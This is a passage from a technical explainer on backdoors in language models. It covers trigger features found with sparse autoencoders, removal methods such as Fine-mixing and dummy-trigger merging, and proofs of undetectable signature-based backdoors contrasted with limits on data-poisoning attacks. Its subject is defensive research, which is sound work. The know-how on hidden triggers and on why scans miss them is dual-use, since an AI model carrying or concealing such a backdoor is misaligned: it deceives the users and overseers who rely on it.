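More selective changes require knowing which components matter. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines two models with language-switching triggers like Gaperon's, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features in the information passed between layers stopped the switch. A defender who removed the features that best detect the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger when they looked for these features, which a defender normally wouldn't.

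### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The trusted base model can help with removal too. Khilar describes Fine-mixing, a 2022 method for BERT that first looks for tokens whose vectors have moved unusually far from their original values:

suspicion of a token = distance its vector moved / log of its frequency

Training updates common words more often, so the defender divides the distance each word's vector has moved by the logarithm of the word's frequency. In an invented example with natural logarithms, a word that occurs 10,000 times and has moved by 0.8 scores 0.09, while a trigger that occurs 100 times and has moved by 2.0 scores 0.43. In the real results, trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words scored below 0.1. The defender then resets the outlying vectors to their original values.

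Resetting token vectors isn't enough if the link between trigger and response is in the layers, as in Shen, Ji and colleagues' task-independent backdoors. It also fails if fine-tuning never changes the token vectors, as in Khilar's models. Fine-mixing therefore also replaces a random share of all the fine-tuned weights with their original values, then trains the mixture briefly on a small clean dataset.

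The toy classifier shows why this can work. Suppose fine-tuning has spread the keyword's weight of 8 evenly over many small weights, and the defender keeps a random quarter of them. The keyword's total weight falls to about 2. The classifier also loses much of what it learned about film reviews, but training on clean reviews restores that. It doesn't restore the keyword's weight, because no clean review contains the keyword. Adding the keyword to a negative review with a score of −4 then gives a logit of −2, or a 12% probability of "positive". Keeping half of the small weights would leave a total of 4 and a probability of 50%, so the defender has to discard enough of the fine-tuning and have enough clean data to replace what was lost.

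A defender without a base model could instead add their own backdoor. In Kim and Lee's *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, the defender adds harmless triggers to the training data so that the model represents them and the attacker's trigger in the same way. Further training then breaks this shared representation. The defender can do this because they know their own triggers and can write as many examples with them as they need.

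Iwahana and colleagues use the same idea to clean a model that already has an unknown backdoor. They add a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, expecting the unknown one to go with it if both use the same later layers. The similarities they measured between triggers make this plausible, but similarity alone doesn't guarantee removal. Suppose the two triggers push a layer's output in directions with a cosine similarity of c, and the defender removes only the dummy's direction. The share of the unknown trigger's push that remains is:

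remaining share = √(1 − c²)

Removing a single direction leaves about 31% of the effect when the similarity is 0.95, 60% when it is 0.8, and 80% when it is 0.6. A keyword trigger and a writing-style trigger had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8, so removing one direction would leave most of the effect, and the defence has to change more of the network. Both triggers in those measurements also had the same target behaviour, so a defender who plants a dummy backdoor that suppresses refusals has less reason to expect it to remove a backdoor that inserts insecure code.

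### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a model that checks whether its input carries a valid digital signature and misbehaves if it does. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible number of test inputs will reveal any difference from the clean model. Their second construction, for a simple kind of two-layer network, hides the backdoor even from a defender who reads all the weights. Khilar cites later proofs of this kind for image models and other deep networks.

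The attacker in these proofs builds the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve the same protection. The paper uses the term verifier, or V, for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. In the toy classifier, V(x) is 1 if the review contains the keyword and 0 otherwise. Each input in the attacker's training data has a poisoned or normal answer, which indicates its value of V. The training run learns V from these examples and produces a model that applies it to new inputs.

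A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. If the backdoored model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's error is at most:

error ≤ ε₁ · P(trigger) + ε₀ · P(no trigger)

If ε₁ is 5%, ε₀ is 1% and half the inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong at most 3% of the time. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, poisoned data can't teach it to the model.

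Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the attacker used a partly secret rule to decide which inputs were triggers. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

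| Secret part of the rule | Backdoor's accuracy on training inputs | Backdoor's accuracy on new inputs | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weights for all 16 numbers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorised many of the hard rule's training examples but could not apply the rule to new inputs, so the attacker had no working backdoor to hide. Keeping part of the easy rule secret gave the attacker no lasting advantage.

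The argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which defenders usually lack. Somebody who had 100 prompts that set off a "cf" backdoor could probably spot the keyword without a theorem. Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing method that searches for likely triggers. For backdoors that required one or two particular strings, the copy needed no more examples than with perfect labels. It needed more for three to eight strings, and for ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

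Khilar presents his scan as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the connection is loose. Khilar's defender has no examples of triggers and relies instead on a trusted base model, which isn't part of Kaneko's proof. The scan shows that some backdoors taught through data leave readable traces in the weights, but Kaneko's argument doesn't imply that they must.

The two sets of proofs are compatible because they concern attackers with different powers. Kaneko's proofs cover poisoned data, in fine-tuning or pre-training, as long as the secret rule affects only the examples' answers. They don't cover an attacker who publishes weights, since that attacker can write a signature check directly into the network. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 for transformers, the type of network language models use. A clean scan of downloaded weights therefore can't prove that they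 contain no backdoor, however good the scanner is.
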